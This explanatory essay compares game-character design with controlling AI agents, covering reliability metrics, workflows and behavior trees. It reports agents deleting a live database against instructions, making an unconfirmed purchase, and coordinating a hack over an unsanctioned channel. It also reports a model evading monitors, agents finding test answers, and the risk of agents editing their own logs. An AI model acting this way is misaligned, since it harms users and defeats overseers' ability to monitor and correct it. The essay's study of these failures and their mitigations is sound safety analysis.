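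AI companies also monitor traces for signs of misbehavior, but this works only if the signs appear there. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well it could monitor the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI also found that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests where researchers had told the model to do so. Yet Astra was less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, which shows that an agent can become harder to monitor even as its behavior improves.

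In a 2025 paper, OpenAI researchers and others called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying its design and extending it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

A studio can improve a bark by making it clearer or more entertaining, but training a model to write traces that please readers could do harm, because the traces might become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

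### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Designers want to foresee, adjust and repair what a character does. People who run agents have even more reason to want this, because an agent's mistakes can be harder to undo than a broken quest, which a player can usually fix by loading an earlier save. Rabanser and colleagues mention that an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and that OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

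*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic, so an average success rate can mislead. Suppose 2 percent of an agent's tasks fail in a way that costs $10 to fix, and one task in 10,000 destroys data worth $100,000. Averaged over all tasks, the common failures cost 20 cents per task and the rare one costs $10 per task. A trial of 1,000 tasks would miss the rare failure about 90 percent of the time.

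### Measuring consistency separately from success

Rabanser and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, measured how reliable agents were separately from how often they succeeded. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 165 research tasks for a general assistant in GAIA and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent tried each task five times.

Their score for *outcome consistency* is the average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. Suppose two agents each succeed 60 percent of the time on ten tasks. One always solves six and always fails the other four, so it scores 1. The other solves each task in three out of five attempts, so it scores (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04. A developer can keep the first agent away from the four tasks it can't do, but can't avoid the second agent's failures this way because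 they occur on every task.

The researchers use "predictability" to mean how well an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success, rather than how well a designer can foresee what a character will do. *Robustness* is how well an agent copes with faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions. The scores come from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, and these four agents show how much they vary.

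| Agent with the | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Predictability | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest overall reliability | 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Highest success rate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Lowest outcome consistency | 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Lowest success rate | 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.69 |

The agent in the bottom row is fairly consistent because it usually fails. Consistency is therefore useful only alongside the success rate.

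Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while success rates climbed. Whether the improvement counts as slight depends partly on the scale. The overall score includes robustness, which was already high for most agents, and the distance from a perfect score falls from 0.31 to 0.13 between the bottom and top rows. In *New Paper*, their summary of an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a straight-line projection would reach perfect reliability in three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99 to 99.9 percent will be about as hard as going from 90 to 99.

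The agents handled server errors well but often did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. A developer who rewrites one sentence of an agent's instructions can't be sure that only the intended behavior will change, as is also true of persona prompts.

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, 1,140 runs in all, and compared the steps the agents took to reach a result. If an agent looks up a contact, checks the calendar and books a meeting in one run but skips the calendar in another, the two sequences differ by one step in three, so their similarity is 0.67. The average similarity was 0.87 for the order of tools, but only 0.69 for the details the agents passed to them, such as dates and search terms.

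Differences in detail between runs mostly did no harm, but differences in which tools the agents used did. When agents used tools in the most consistent order, 90.2 percent of runs were correct, compared with 61.2 percent in the rest. Agents were least consistent on vague requests, so a clearer request may help more than a different model. However, these were older models using simulated tools, and hard tasks could have lowered both consistency and success. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found a similar gap, but it reversed on hard tasks for three of four models. Inconsistency is a useful warning sign, but consistency doesn't guarantee a correct result.

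In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether models fail in the same way each time. They split error into squared bias, which measures consistent mistakes, and variance, which measures inconsistent ones. If the right answer is 10 and a model always gives 12, the squared bias is 4 and the variance is 0. If another model gives 8 half the time and 12 the other half, the squared bias is 0 and the variance is 4. The total error is the same, but only the first model makes a consistent mistake that a developer could correct by subtracting 2.

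Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence comes from 2025 models on tasks that mostly had a known right answer. Variance can also make up a larger share of error even while the number of inconsistent errors falls. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over several days on an unsanctioned message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). So unwanted behavior can also be sustained and organized.

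According to The Decoder, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wants investigations of such misbehavior to establish its scope and root cause. Investigators should also ask whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. To find out, they would have to change the circumstances and run the agent again, because a log only records what happened.

### Paying for surprises

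Customers often buy an agent because they can't specify the solution themselves. If Sumner had known every change that Bun needed, a simple conversion program could have made them. The premise that unforeseen behavior does more harm than good is therefore much weaker for agents than for a guard's pathfinding.

But agents also find solutions that nobody wants. The Princeton researchers found that their agents often went straight to an online copy of GAIA for the answers, which were also in a folder the agents could open. The agents could therefore score well without the skill the test was meant to measure, much as an archer can shoot an ogre safely from a rock the ogre can't reach. The team blocked the copies it knew of and removed the answers from the folder.

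The value of unforeseen solutions depends heavily on how many bad ones someone catches in time. If 90 percent of them save $100 each and the other 10 percent cost $2,000 each, the average solution loses $110. If a check stops 80 percent of the bad ones before they take effect, the average solution gains $50 before the cost of checking. Such checks are easier in software than in most jobs, because an agent can work on a copy of the code and run the tests before anything reaches users.

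Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest, more speculatively, that agents could explore different strategies during development and then follow a fixed plan once in use. The designer who wanted to "lock things down" once a character behaved well had much the same idea.

### Workflows and model-directed agents

The conclusion that designers should author most behavior assumes that they can list the situations that matter. They can do that for a prison with one canteen and two gates, but an agent that reads email may receive any request.

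In December 2024, Anthropic's *Building effective agents* described two ways to build systems with language models. In a *workflow*, a developer's code determines the steps, and models carry out some of them. In what Anthropic calls an *agent*, the model directs its own steps. The company recommended workflows for well-defined tasks because they are predictable and consistent. It recommended agents for open-ended problems where nobody can specify the steps in advance, but warned that an agent's errors can compound.

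Suppose a shop handles refunds with a workflow that finds the order, checks the refund rules, asks an employee to approve any amount over $100, and then pays. If a customer asks for a refund on an order his wife placed under her name, the workflow finds no order and stops. A model-directed agent might find the order by searching for the address, or it might refund a stranger.

*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that loops and branches belong in ordinary code because a model's choice of the next step is probabilistic. Suppose an agent must check 200 files and, after each one, has a 99.5 percent chance of correctly going on to the next. It gets through all 200 about 37 percent of the time, while a loop in code does so every time. The paper calls this a structural fault that more capable models won't remove. More capable models still couldn't guarantee that the agent finishes, but one that made only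 one such mistake in 100,000 steps would finish 99.8 percent of the time, which is enough for many jobs. The loop also can't ensure that the model checks each file properly.

By 2026, the distinction between workflows and agents had become less clear. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the model can write the workflow itself as a script for the task the user describes. The script controls the loops and branches and can start hundreds of agents. The plan is fixed before the work begins, and users can read it first, although some settings skip this review.

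The tool also prevents the script from using the clock or random numbers, so that a relaunched run makes the same requests. Games must likewise control both for deterministic replay. If a script starts agents A, B, C and D in that order and B fails, a relaunch reuses A's saved result and runs the other three again. Those three may act differently this time, so the user can repeat the plan but not the decisions inside each agent.

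A fixed plan is also easier to check for missing safeguards. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes workflows as graphs of steps, with approval gates before irreversible actions. Software can extract the graph from the source code, so before any agent runs, a developer could look for a path that reaches a payment without passing through a gate.

### Language models inside behavior trees

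Some developers have put language models into the behavior trees that game programmers use. *Behavior Trees Enable Structured Programming of Language Model Agents* (2024) presents Dendron, a software library that draws on work in games and robotics. In Dendron, a language model can serve as a leaf of the tree, either judging a condition such as "the customer is angry" or carrying out an action.

In *ReAcTree* (2025), the leaves are whole agents, and the nodes above them determine when each one runs:

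- A *sequence* runs its agents in order and stops at the first failure.
- A *fallback* runs them in order and stops at the first success.
- A *parallel* node runs all of them and combines the results.

If each agent succeeds 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, a fallback with two agents succeeds 96 percent of the time and a sequence of five succeeds 33 percent. This calculation assumes that agents report their own success correctly. The tree guarantees the order of the steps but not the accuracy of these reports, so if an agent reports that it has backed up a database when it hasn't, the sequence moves on to deleting the original.

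A model can also write the behavior tree. *CommandSwarm* (2026), which generates trees for groups of robots, notes that software can inspect such a tree and reject it if it uses a forbidden action. *ORDER* (2026) describes behavior trees as valuable because operators can follow their logic, but warns that small models often produce invalid trees when writing them as free text.

A valid behavior tree may still be useless. In *Does Research-Paper Context Improve LLM-Generated Quadruped Navigation?* (2026), a language model wrote behavior nodes for a four-legged robot. At first, a node that triggered took full control of the robot. The researchers later restricted nodes to extending the robot's basic navigation. Reducing collisions is no use if the robot never arrives, and none of the ten nodes made its intended improvement while still completing the task.

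In these systems, the model proposes a plan or an action and ordinary rules enforce limits on it, which *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes as typical of modern agents. The survey gives cooldowns in games and approvals in companies as examples of such rules. A cooldown prevents a character from repeating an attack too soon, however highly the rest of the software ranks that attack.

### What agent developers can take from games

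The best argument for applying the lesson to agents relies on methods that let people control behavior they didn't write, not on players or their enjoyment.

Limiting an agent's actions is the simplest of these methods. An agent without permission to delete accounts can't delete them, whatever instructions it receives. Changing a tool can also prevent errors. Anthropic's coding agent made mistakes with relative file paths, which depend on the folder the agent is in. The developers changed the tool to require full paths, and the model then used it without errors. This change didn't require retraining the model. It was a local adjustment with a known effect, which is what designers want from a tunable character.

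Agent developers also have close equivalents of the displays and recordings that game programmers use. They can log every file an agent reads and every command it runs, then repeat the task with one fact changed. The agent's neural network is still hard to interpret, but so is the network that positions the goalkeeper in a football video game.

Developers can also increase an agent's freedom in stages. Rabanser and colleagues suggest minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves a test environment, with higher minimums for agents that work unattended than for those whose output a person reviews. In August 2026, OpenAI applied a related rule to its research, keeping many computing jobs paused until they had moved to environments with stricter security. This approach is slow, and an agent that behaves well in testing may still encounter something new outside the test environment.

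### Where games are a poor guide

The lesson may not apply to capable agents, because games are closed worlds. A designer can list everything a guard can do, but for an agent that can run any command on a computer, the single entry "run a command" covers almost everything. Developers can limit the agent's effects instead of its actions, for example by giving it a copy of the database, a budget of $50 and no internet access. However, each limit also rules out useful work, and some jobs have to be done in the live system.

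Studios can also repair most of their mistakes easily. Frontier refunded the ships that players lost to impossible weapons in *Elite Dangerous*, but a refund can't restore a medical record that an agent has deleted. Control therefore matters more for agents, but the difference also weakens the evidence from games. Studios could tolerate rare faults in their characters, so their success doesn't show that their methods would catch a rare disaster. Aviation is a better model for that problem. Rabanser and colleagues took their measures from aviation and other safety-critical fields, and they cite an American target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

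Another difference is that designers judge characters by feel, whereas tests can show whether a program works, so an agent's developer can leave more of the method to the agent. But tests cover only the requirements someone wrote down. Anthropic says that human review remains crucial for checking whether an agent's code fits the wider system. A cleanup agent could pass every test of speed and accuracy and still delete a record the company is legally required to keep.

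Perhaps the most serious objection is that capable agents, unlike game characters, may be able to interfere with the tools developers use to examine them. A guard has no action that alters the debugging display, but an agent with access to files may be able to change its own log or find the answers to its test. Astra could evade a monitor when researchers told it to. Developers can reduce this risk by having separate software record the agent's actions where the agent can't edit them. Such a record would show which accounts an agent deleted, but not why it deleted them.
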